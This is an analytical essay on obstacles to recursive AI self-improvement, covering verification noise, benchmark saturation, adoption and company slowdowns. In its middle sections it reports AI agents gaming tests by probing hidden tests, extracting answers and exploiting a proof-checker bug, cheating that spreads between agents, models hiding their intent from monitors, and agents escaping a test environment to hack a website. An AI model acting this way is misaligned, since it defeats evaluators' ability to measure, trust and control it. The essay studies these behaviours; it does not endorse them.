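If a model passed, it would be hard to argue that AI only recombines what people have written, as long as no later physics had leaked into the training text. The researchers would also have to word their question carefully, because asking for a theory in which matter curves space and time would give away most of the answer. A failure would be less informative, because far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models train on, and a model with poor sample efficiency might fail just because it had too little text to learn from.

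The 1911 date also makes the test easier than the thought experiment about Newton. By then Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. The model would still have to connect these ideas and find the equations that relate them.

AI research may need fewer leaps of this kind than physics. The Transformer, for example, combined attention, a technique already used in translation programs, with other familiar components. If most future improvements are similar, an AI that could only recombine human ideas could still improve its own software a great deal. The abstraction barrier would then matter most for fundamental science and for developing learning methods unlike any that people have tried.

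## Telling whether a change is an improvement

An AI that only recombined known techniques could still propose thousands of changes to its own software, but it would have to find out which ones work. It would need a verifier, which is any procedure that judges whether a change is good. In each round of self-improvement, the system proposes changes, the verifier scores them, and the next round builds on those with the highest scores. Scoring errors accumulate because later rounds build on changes that were wrongly scored as good.

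Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 proposed changes help, and that the verifier accepts 90% of the helpful changes and 5% of the unhelpful ones. It then accepts 45 helpful changes and about 48 unhelpful ones, so more than half of the accepted changes are not improvements. If each unhelpful change does a fifth as much harm as a helpful change does good, there is still a net gain worth about 35 helpful changes. Now suppose that ideas get harder to find and only 10 in 1,000 changes help. The same verifier accepts 9 helpful changes and about 50 unhelpful ones, so the system gets slightly worse even though good ideas remain. If the verifier accepted only 1% of the unhelpful changes, there would again be a net gain, worth about 7 helpful changes.

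A verifier that is good enough today may be too weak later. Ding and Wang also argue that errors in the verifier limit how far a self-improvement loop can go. Genewein and colleagues count this among the most plausible practical barriers to recursive self-improvement. They think the process could stall or degenerate rapidly unless feedback improves as fast as the AI does.

### Small gains need large tests

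Much of the progress in AI comes from many small changes that add up, and small changes are hard to measure. Say a model answers 70% of test questions correctly and a changed version answers 71%. A company wants 95% confidence that a difference isn't due to chance, and an 80% probability of detecting a real one. The number of independent questions it needs for each model is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.71 × 0.29) / 0.01² ≈ 33,000

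The number of questions needed to detect a gain depends on the chosen confidence level, the chosen probability of detecting a real gain, and how much the two scores vary by chance. Detecting a gain half as large takes about four times as many questions. With 1,000 questions per model, only gains of at least five or six points would show up reliably.

The company needs fewer questions if it gives both versions the same ones. If the versions disagree on 10% of the questions, about 7,800 are enough. But two training runs with the same method also differ by chance, and the company can reduce this uncertainty only with more runs, which use scarce compute, not with more questions.

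Picking the best of many candidates exaggerates the gain, because the top score usually reflects luck as well as real improvement. The table shows this for 100 changes whose real effects vary around zero with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. Each changed model answers a separate set of questions, and the original model is known to score 70%.

| Questions per candidate | Apparent gain of the winner, in points | Real gain of the winner, in points |
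|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.8 | 0.4 |
| 10,000 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 33,000 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Unlimited | 1.3 | 1.3 |

With 1,000 questions, about nine tenths of the winning candidate's apparent gain is luck. A second test on new questions would correct the estimate of that gain, but it wouldn't find the better candidates that the first test missed. Each round of selection would bring about a third of the progress that a perfect test would allow.

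This kind of noise slows progress, but a company can reduce it by screening all the candidates on a short test and then giving the most promising ones a longer test. The noise also limits how much adding AI researchers helps. If there are 10,000 candidates instead of 100, and each is still tested on 1,000 questions, the winner's apparent gain rises to 5.9 points but its real gain rises only to 0.6. A hundred times as many proposals would then make progress about 50% faster.

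### Tests that run out

Larger tests reduce noise, but any fixed test stops being useful once models can do nearly everything in it. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from history to astronomy, was for years the usual test of language models. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that scores rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4. Leading models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%, and companies have stopped reporting the results. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so even a model that answered every question correctly would not score much above 93%.

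Researchers responded with a harder exam, Humanity's Last Exam. When it was released in early 2025, the best model scored 13.4%. By April 2026 the record was 44.7%. In November, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, from Anthropic, reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools.

Harder exams can measure improvement only as long as somebody knows the answers. Genewein and colleagues call it the "evaluation problem" when AI surpasses the people who would mark its work, or produces more of it than they can read. A verifier for the step to superintelligence would have to give frequent, detailed scores above the human level. It would also have to measure general intelligence, since a system can do well on many separate tests without being good at much else. Nobody knows how to build a finite test that does this, and Genewein and colleagues see a serious possibility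 that an evaluation crisis will slow progress.

Without a general test, a company could still improve its AI one skill at a time, and a software intelligence explosion mainly requires skill at AI research. The lack of a general test would matter more if gains on the tested skills stopped carrying over to other skills, as Reed expects them to.

The best-known attempt to avoid saturation has also had problems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* ranks software tasks by how long they take a human expert. A model's time horizon is the task length at which METR's fitted curve predicts it has a 50% chance of success. This puts very different models on one scale, from about two seconds for GPT-2 to about three hours for GPT-5.

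METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee notes that time horizons double every six or seven months, so the interval covers about two years of progress. Because the interval is so wide, the chart could not establish whether AI progress was accelerating, although it seemed to show that it was.

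The estimate lost precision because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving few that could show the upper limit of its ability. METR (2026) had enlarged its suite to 228 tasks, but only 31 take people eight hours or longer. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could move the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. METR now calls all measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

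Longer tasks would help for a while. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more. AI companies could easily afford that, but few experienced programmers can leave their jobs for a month to be timed. The method also can't be used for tasks that no person can finish, because they have no human completion time.

Evaluation takes time too. METR's roughly 1,000 runs per model should take about a day, but an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks because equipment fails and people have to review suspicious results. This delay hardly matters while new models are months apart, but in the earlier example of ever shorter training runs, the sixth generation took only about 12 days. A company moving at that pace would have to automate the review, or build the next generation before it had finished checking the last.

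### Passing the test without doing the task

Sometimes a system gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in the test. Researchers call this reward hacking, or cheating, whether or not the system means to deceive. Chance errors tend to cancel out over many questions, but cheating always raises the score, so adding more questions of the same kind doesn't correct for it.

METR (2026) found more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its standard software. In one task the model hid code in its trial submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. In another it extracted source code that gave away the answer. The estimated time horizon then depended on how METR counted such attempts:

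| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

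Later models cheat at very different rates. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an AI agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

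These rates depend heavily on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that CheatBench, from the Center for AI Safety, puts Claude Opus 5.5 at 11% and the next most honest model at 39%. Both tests rank Claude well ahead of Grok, so the comparison between models is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

It is also unclear whether better models cheat less. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its hacking tests, which put some systems and methods off limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model checked tried to cheat, and finds no clear trend with capability. The rates in The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* include 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Training methods seem to matter more than capability. GPT-6.2 Astra's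 low rate in Gray Swan's test suggests that companies can train away much of this behaviour, at least the kind that current tests detect.

Even a 0.8% cheating rate could do a lot of damage in self-improvement, because selection favours the highest-scoring results. If 1,000 AI researchers each submit one result, 8 of the results will come from cheating. If those 8 score highest and nobody notices, a company that adopts the top ten will adopt all 8. Gray Swan therefore recommends aiming for a rate very close to zero, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*.

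Cheating can also spread between AI agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that only a cheat could pass. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. The rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's cheat after the system had accepted it, and 4% among those that saw only honest work.

Catching cheats only partly solved the problem. After an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw one still cheated. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of the others. This difference almost disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. After three rounds, the overall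 cheating rate was 12% with warnings from honest agents and 30% without them.

These figures don't show how often agents would cheat in ordinary research, where an honest solution usually exists. Most of the experiments also used a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But the spread of cheating is a problem for the idea that millions of AI researchers could learn from one another's work at once. Their shared record would pass on cheats as well as discoveries, and copies of one model are likely to respond to a cheat in the same way.

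Genewein and colleagues describe a case closer to research, where a group of agents tried to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others soon did the same. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott, but they had no way to stop the cheats.

Models also often suspect that a task is a test. AISI reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of cases.

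### Proof checkers and human referees

Mathematics has the best verifier available. An author writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from the rules. The program doesn't have to understand the idea behind the proof or be as capable as its author, so it works just as well when the author is a superhuman AI. It can also check proofs that are too long for people to check by hand, such as the first version of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge produced with Claude, which was 17 million lines long.

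Much AI mathematics is still released without such a check. Of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 45% came with code for a proof checker, according to the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). That leaves almost 400 for people to read. OpenAI withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts…* (2026). Proof checkers catch such mistakes automatically.

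The same method can verify software, and AI is greatly reducing the work involved. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic describes a project with Theorem in which Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found. Some of the proofs show that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

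A proof covers only the property someone wrote down. A program proved free of memory errors can still give wrong answers, and the agents that rewrote their conjectures produced valid proofs of the wrong statements. Someone has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended one, though that usually takes much less work than checking the proof.

Proof helps with only part of AI research. If an AI rewrites a piece of training code to run faster, a proof can show that the new version computes the same results, and timing both versions shows how much faster it is. No known theorem can establish that a new training method will produce a more capable model, so finding out still takes experiments. Like the shortage of compute for experiments, this need for testing favours efficiency gains over new designs.

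Where people must judge the work, they are already struggling to keep up. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers for each of its previous two editions, but its public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, showed 1,665 in November 2026. If the number of referees and the time they spend stay the same, each paper gets about half as much attention. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee writes that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee now limits each author to five submissions and requires a video in which an author explains the work.

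The new rules only ration the referees' time, but the committee also lets referees use AI, which could free up more of it. If AI checks that the proofs are correct, people can concentrate on whether a result is new and important. Their judgement would still limit the pace, as in the Amdahl example, but they would need much less time for each paper.

### Better verifiers

Genewein and colleagues propose two ways to extend evaluation beyond the human level, one of which is to automate the creation of tests. One system can set problems for another to solve, or two systems can compete, as when AlphaZero played against itself. The SuperARC test generates puzzles of adjustable complexity.

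Tests built from games or automatically generated puzzles cannot run out of questions. Many don't need human answers either, because the rules of a game determine the winner and a system can construct a puzzle from its solution. They can also be large enough to detect small improvements despite noise. Detecting that a new version wins 51% of games against the old one, with no draws, takes about 20,000 games, which is practical if each game is short. But a system may become superhuman at the generated puzzles and gain little elsewhere, so automated tests address saturation well without solving the problem of measuring general intelligence. Pretraining loss also keeps falling as models improve, but it misses much of what makes them useful.

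AI can also help judge work that has no automatic check. In Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats (0.6%), much lower than the 5% error rate in the example of accepted changes. However, the instructions had explicitly forbidden these cheats, and the reviewer could see them in the code. AISI used an AI monitor on its own tests but had to revise it several times and still treats the results as a lower bound. It expects such methods to become less effective as models improve.

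Asking a model about its behaviour doesn't reliably reveal cheating. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models described the behaviour as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the attempts.

The danger is greater when developers use the judge's verdicts in training, because the model may then learn to avoid detection instead of cheating less. Vaid cites a 2025 experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues in which a monitor of the model's reasoning became part of the training reward. Agents under strong pressure to score well kept cheating but hid their intention. METR therefore found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, and would be more worried if future models showed far fewer problems. A low cheating rate could mean either that training has worked or that the model has learned what the tests look for.

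Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some tests secret and never using them in training. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, and Vaid recommends that a system accept only work that has passed hidden tests. These tests need to be well protected, since GPT-5.6 Sol uncovered hidden tests. Each use of a secret test also reveals a little information. If a company uses one to pick the best of 100 models, the winner's score is again too high, so the company needs another secret test to measure the real gain.

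A large piece of work is easier to judge if it can be split into parts. Genewein and colleagues mention iterated amplification, a method proposed by the AI researcher Paul Christiano and others. In it, a weaker judge uses AI assistants to break a hard question into simpler ones and combine the answers. This method works better for a long calculation than for a research plan whose merit depends on how its parts fit together.

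They also propose giving AI open-ended goals, such as scientific progress, that it could hardly reach without general intelligence. This can work above the human level in mathematics, where a proof of an open problem can be checked without a known answer to compare it with. In other sciences, evidence of success takes longer to arrive and is less clear.

If a new generation of AI appears every three months and a scientific result takes a year to confirm, four more generations will appear before anyone knows whether the first was a real advance. A company could use quick tests to guide each generation and the slower results to check whether those tests still measure the right thing. Progress could then continue at the pace of the quick tests, but a flaw in them might go unnoticed for a year, and correcting it could mean discarding four generations of work.

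## How fast capable systems come into use

Once researchers know that an AI system can do a task, its developer still has to release it, other firms have to start using it, and their staff have to get more done with it. The wait for release can be short. Willison (2026) guesses that OpenAI's staff began using the model that became GPT-6 Astra in late July 2026, about six weeks before customers could. Adoption and its effect on output usually take years, so someone can correctly predict when AI will be able to do a job and still be badly wrong about when the job will change.

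### The case for decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think adoption limits how fast AI will change the economy. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes the invention of methods, the building of products, early use by individuals and the adaptation of whole organisations, each with its own speed limit. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, even if its abilities keep growing quickly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that many limits on AI lie outside the technology, so AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. Air traffic control, for instance, still relies on mid-20th-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks of not modernising it.

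Their main historical case is the electrification of factories. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power to every machine. The first owners to adopt electricity often just replaced the engine with a large motor, which brought little advantage, as Narayanan explained in an interview with O'Reilly. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor, arranged the machines in the order of the work and reorganised jobs to match. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but productivity in American factories did not surge until the 1920s. The gains from steam took even longer. The IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that they came only after 1830, some sixty years after James Watt patented his engine.

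AI workers are much easier to add than motors. A company with access to enough chips can start a thousand copies of a trained system in minutes, and can share what one copy learns about its procedures with all the others. AI can also do part of the reorganising. Old software often slows firms' adoption of new technology, but Genewein and colleagues mention a case in which AI translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. If an established firm refuses to change, a new one built around AI can take its customers.

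This argument is strongest for work done on computers inside a single firm, and weaker where a regulator has to approve the change or several organisations have to change together. Séb Krier's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the example of Indian drug makers in the 1990s. They invented much cheaper ways to manufacture medicines, but spent years on trials and dealings with regulators before they reshaped the industry.

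The slow effects of AI so far are compatible with both views. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

### How many firms use AI, and how much

Estimates of the share of firms using AI range from about a quarter to 86%. The lowest comes from the US Census Bureau, which asks employers whether they used AI in any part of their business in the past two weeks. Between 19 October and 1 November 2026, 24.2% said yes, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. The highest comes from a Goldman Sachs survey of US small businesses, reported in The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches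 86 pc* (2026). The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses spending records from Ramp, a corporate card provider. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey of executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

| Group | Date | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| American employers (Census Bureau) | October 2026 | 24% |
| Firms in Ramp's records | September 2026 | More than half pay for it |
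| Firms of nearly 6,000 executives | Published February 2026 | 69% |
| 2,473 graduates of a Goldman Sachs programme for small businesses | August 2026 | 86% |

Much of the difference comes from which firms or people are included. The Census Bureau counts a shop with three employees as much as a bank with 100,000. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18% of American firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when firms were weighted by number of employees. Goldman Sachs asked only people who had been through its own programme, and Ramp's customers may be quicker than most to buy new software.

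AI adoption is rising steadily. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, plotted the Census figures by firm size. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share using AI rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. At that pace, it would pass 90% in about three years. Among all firms, the share rose from 18% to about 24.6% in roughly ten months, a pace that would take it past 90% in about eight years. Adoption rarely follows a straight line, but both projections suggest that AI is spreading faster than electricity did.

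The most recent Census figure is hard to interpret because the Bureau, following a presidential order, replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in its question. The share of firms answering "do not know" then rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, while the share answering yes fell from 24.6% to 24.2%. The small fall may therefore be unrelated to how many firms use AI.

Most of these firms use AI lightly. The executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. Only 18% of the AI users in the Goldman Sachs survey had fully integrated AI into their core operations. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against confusing access with use. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any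 given day.

But existing users can increase their use of AI much faster than new firms adopt it. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (December 2026) reports that the average business user sent 3.5 times as many weekly requests to its large reasoning models in November as in April. Requests to all its models rose only by a factor of 1.4.

### Why productivity has barely moved

Output per hour in American business was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) puts average growth at 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. Productivity is therefore growing faster than before the pandemic, but its growth did not speed up further over the past year. The 3.6% in the headline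 is an annualised rate for a single quarter, and such rates vary widely.

AI seems to have contributed little to the recent improvement in US productivity. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found that a few industries account for most of the gains since late 2022. Productivity grew faster in industries that use more AI, but adoption explains little of the overall shift. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* finds only modest growth in total factor productivity, which adjusts for how much equipment workers have. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, quoted by Fortune (2026), is more optimistic, because information and communication companies have raised output while cutting staff. AI could be having a large effect in those industries that isn't yet clear in the national figures.

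The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* lists three things that determine the effect: how many people use AI, how intensively they use it and how much it improves their work. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that about 41% of American workers used generative AI for work in November 2025. Suppose they used it for 1.5 hours of a 40-hour week, like the executives, and got 50% more done in that time. The gain for the whole economy would be

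0.41 × (1.5 / 40) × 0.5 ≈ 0.8%

and it would have built up over several years, so it would be hard to detect. If the same workers used AI for half their hours, the gain would be about 10%. A large effect therefore doesn't have to wait until every firm has adopted AI.

Forecasts also differ widely. BMO, a Canadian bank, reports that most private-sector economists expect generative AI to add 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while Anthropic, which has an interest in a high number, expects 1.0 to 1.2. Baily, Byrne and colleagues point out that generative AI can also make research more efficient, as the microscope did, but that such technologies have historically taken a long time to integrate. We can learn little from these estimates about AI that could do whole jobs by itself.

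### Paid work within reach

AI's ability to do paid work has grown much faster than its use. The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, measures how often evaluators judge AI agents' work on real freelance projects to be at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which were about two months older. The top score rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months. In the last ten of those months, the share of American firms using AI rose only from 18% to about 24%.

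The score doesn't mean that AI could take over 41% of remote work. Each project comes with a written brief and the necessary files, so the AI doesn't have to find out what a client wants or win the contract. The index also leaves out work that colleagues do together over months, and all physical work. And it measures quality without showing whether a client would save money. A client who gives an AI ten such projects can expect about four acceptable results, but has to check all ten to find them.

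### The cost of checking

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that such checking will limit how much the economy gains from AI. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates, but the cost of checking the result does not, because it depends on people's time and on how long mistakes take to appear. They think this is why AI first became popular for chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can judge in seconds.

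The two costs divide work into four groups:

| | People can afford to check it | People cannot afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | AI does the work and people check it | AI can do the work, but nobody can tell how well |
| Hard to automate | People do the work, and others can check it | People do the work and rely on experience |

As AI gets cheaper, firms can afford to automate more work, but checking much of that work remains too expensive. They must then either wait or use AI without checks.

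Take a task that a person does in ten hours for $500. An AI does it for $20, but a share *e* of its results are wrong, and each error that nobody catches costs the firm $5,000. A check costs *c* and catches every error, after which a person redoes the task. The average cost per task is then

AI with a check: 20 + *c* + 500*e*

AI without a check: 20 + 5,000*e*

The table compares a two-hour check costing $100 with a nine-hour check costing $450. The first error rate is that of the best agent on the Remote Labor Index.

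| Error rate | Person | AI with two-hour check | AI with nine-hour check | AI without a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | $500 | $415 | $765 | $2,970 |
| 20% | $500 | $220 | $570 | $1,020 |
| 5% | $500 | $145 | $495 | $270 |
| 1% | $500 | $125 | $475 | $70 |

If a check takes two hours, the firm saves money with AI even at an error rate of 59%, and it should keep checking until the rate falls to about 2%. If a check takes nine hours, checking is never the cheapest choice, so the firm should keep the person until the error rate falls to 9.6% and then switch to unchecked AI. Cutting the AI's price from $20 to $1 would only raise that threshold to 10%.

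The firm may switch too early if others bear part of the damage. Suppose each error also costs customers $5,000. At an error rate of 8%, the firm saves $80 per task by using unchecked AI, while its customers lose an average of $400. Catalini and colleagues want liability rules that make firms pay for such harm. These rules would slow adoption but also give firms a reason to invest in better checks.

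The example assumes the firm knows the error rate, which it can learn only by checking a sample. If 300 results contain no errors, the firm can be 95% confident the rate is below about 1%. At $450 each, those checks cost $135,000. Unchecked AI at a 1% error rate saves $430 per task, so a firm with 10,000 such tasks a year would recover the cost in less than two weeks. A firm with 100 a year would need about three years, and its AI supplier would probably have replaced the model long before then. This may be one reason large firms adopt AI faster.

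The main uncertainty is whether checking will stay slow. In the example, a tool that cut the check from nine hours to two would make AI worth using at an error rate of 20%, even if the AI doing the work did not improve. Proof checkers and automatic software tests already shorten checking for some tasks, and AI reviewers may do so for others. Catalini and colleagues warn that one AI may miss another's mistakes because the two share blind spots. They also expect fewer people to become good at checking, since experts learn by doing the routine work that AI takes over first.

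### Computing power for many users

Serving many users also takes a lot of chips, but a lack of chips doesn't explain why most firms still used so little AI. Todd estimates that one H100 can run ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. At that rate, the chips in operation at the end of 2025 could run about 160 million workers at once. Because they can work 168 hours a week instead of 40, they would work as many hours as about 670 million people. Even a quarter of the chips could have supplied about as many hours of work as everyone employed in the United States.

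Chips could become a tighter limit as models improve. If a stronger model needs ten times as much computation per task, the same chips can run only a tenth as many AI workers. Algorithms improving threefold a year would take about two years to make up the difference. Genewein and colleagues note that some users will always need the strongest models. In cyber-defence, for example, cheaper AI gives both attackers and defenders a reason to use more of it.

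They also think companies might use much of their new computing power for AI research instead of serving customers. Prices would then stay higher and fewer firms would adopt AI, but research would go faster. In that case, slow adoption would result from rapid AI progress.

### Whether slow adoption delays superintelligence

The clearest way slow adoption could delay superintelligence is by reducing revenue. Krier argues that customers' spending eventually has to justify the cost of training, and quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that a company spending $1 trillion a year on compute in 2027 could go bankrupt if its revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold. A company that expects slow adoption will therefore order fewer chips, which slows scaling and leaves less compute for experiments.

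Revenue can grow quickly without broad adoption. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found that between 17% and 20% of American firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. Yet Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled over three of those months. Existing customers can spend much more, and a few industries can account for most of the revenue.

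The median OpenAI researcher's daily use of AI rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, according to a chart that Willison reproduces. Over 250 working days, $600 a day would come to $150,000 a year. If half of that went to running costs, 2.7 million such customers would provide the roughly $200 billion a year needed to recover a $1 trillion investment over five years. Few employers would pay that much for today's models, but the calculation shows that AI companies could finance a great deal of growth from sales to programmers and researchers alone.

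Adoption also supplies data on jobs that AI has not yet learned, so slow adoption could delay the broad skills that superintelligence requires. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts the idea of building superintelligence in a laboratory with the view that progress depends on real-world use. Adoption limits progress directly if Reed is right that AI must learn most skills through such use, but it matters mainly after the explosion in AI research if Davidson is right.

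AI companies can use their best models for their own research before anyone else has them, including models they hold back for safety reasons. They don't need to persuade a customer or connect the AI to another firm's old software, and their staff know its weaknesses. The rise from almost nothing to $600 a day took about six months, while the executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues still used AI for only 1.5 hours a week. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (Foundation for American Innovation, February 2026) predicted that AI would increase each leading company's effective workforce from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two.

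Krier doubts that internal use avoids most of the obstacles. Even if AI agents traded mainly with one another and built data centres and robots without waiting for human consumers, they would still need permits, power lines and people's judgement about acceptable risks. This is a strong argument against a sudden transformation of the whole economy, but a weaker one against a software intelligence explosion, which needs few of these things while it runs on chips that a company already has.

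Slow adoption would therefore matter most in the years before AI can do research alone, because revenue from those years pays for the chips available once it can. If software progress then accelerated sharply, the acceleration could be over within a year, before most firms had time to reorganise. Otherwise, further progress would depend more on new chips and real-world data, and adoption would keep limiting the pace. In the faster case, surveys of firms and national productivity figures would give almost no warning, because both could look much as they do now while AI improved rapidly inside a few companies.

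## Deliberate delay by companies, governments and the public

People can also slow AI on purpose, as when a company postpones a training run or a government forbids one. How long this delays progress depends on what the decision restricts, what triggers it and what ends it. A fixed delay adds the same number of days however fast AI is improving, while one that ends only when developers meet a safety condition could last indefinitely.

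The leading companies began to delay their own work in autumn 2026. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. His two reasons, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), were the Hugging Face incident and AI's growing role in building its successors. He asked companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. He also asked democratic countries to coordinate limits on the pace of progress and to seek agreement with authoritarian states.

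Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind voiced support that weekend, as Das (2026) reports in *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down*. According to AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026), more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to help pace automated AI development.

Both companies described what they had done on 30 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* mentions a pause in September "at a real competitive cost". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced measures at Anthropic and proposed a law. Parekh (2026) gives the details in *AI*.

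| Measure | What it holds back | Trigger | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Safety and security work | Not published |
| Anthropic's training delay | Pretraining of its next model | Higher goals for security and alignment | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Use of a new model to make later ones more capable | End of training of a model that advances the frontier | 14 days |
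| Anthropic's release pause | General release of new frontier models | Inadequate filters against misuse | Until the filters improve |
| Waiting period in Amodei's proposed law | Use of a new model to make later ones more capable | A model with significantly greater capabilities | 60 to 90 days at first; an agency could extend it |
| OpenAI's proposed capability limits | Progress beyond a threshold | A model reaches the threshold | Until developers show sufficient safeguards |

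Anthropic describes its own steps as experiments, so it could drop them. In the filing for its November share sale, it told investors that its call to slow down "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". It announced the training delay less than two weeks after the shares began trading.

### Delaying release and delaying research

On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that their strongest internal models can be released safely. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises the two main worries, that reinforcement learning can teach a model to game its tests and that the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning. Some employees want training to stop, while others think the problems can be fixed. Staff have also discussed keeping future frontier models for internal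 use only.

That policy would slow adoption but not necessarily research. Research might even speed up for a while if companies ran experiments on the chips they would have used to serve the new model to customers. Later, research would slow because companies would have less revenue to buy chips. And an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a compromise in which companies offer the models only through business, scientific and mathematical applications.

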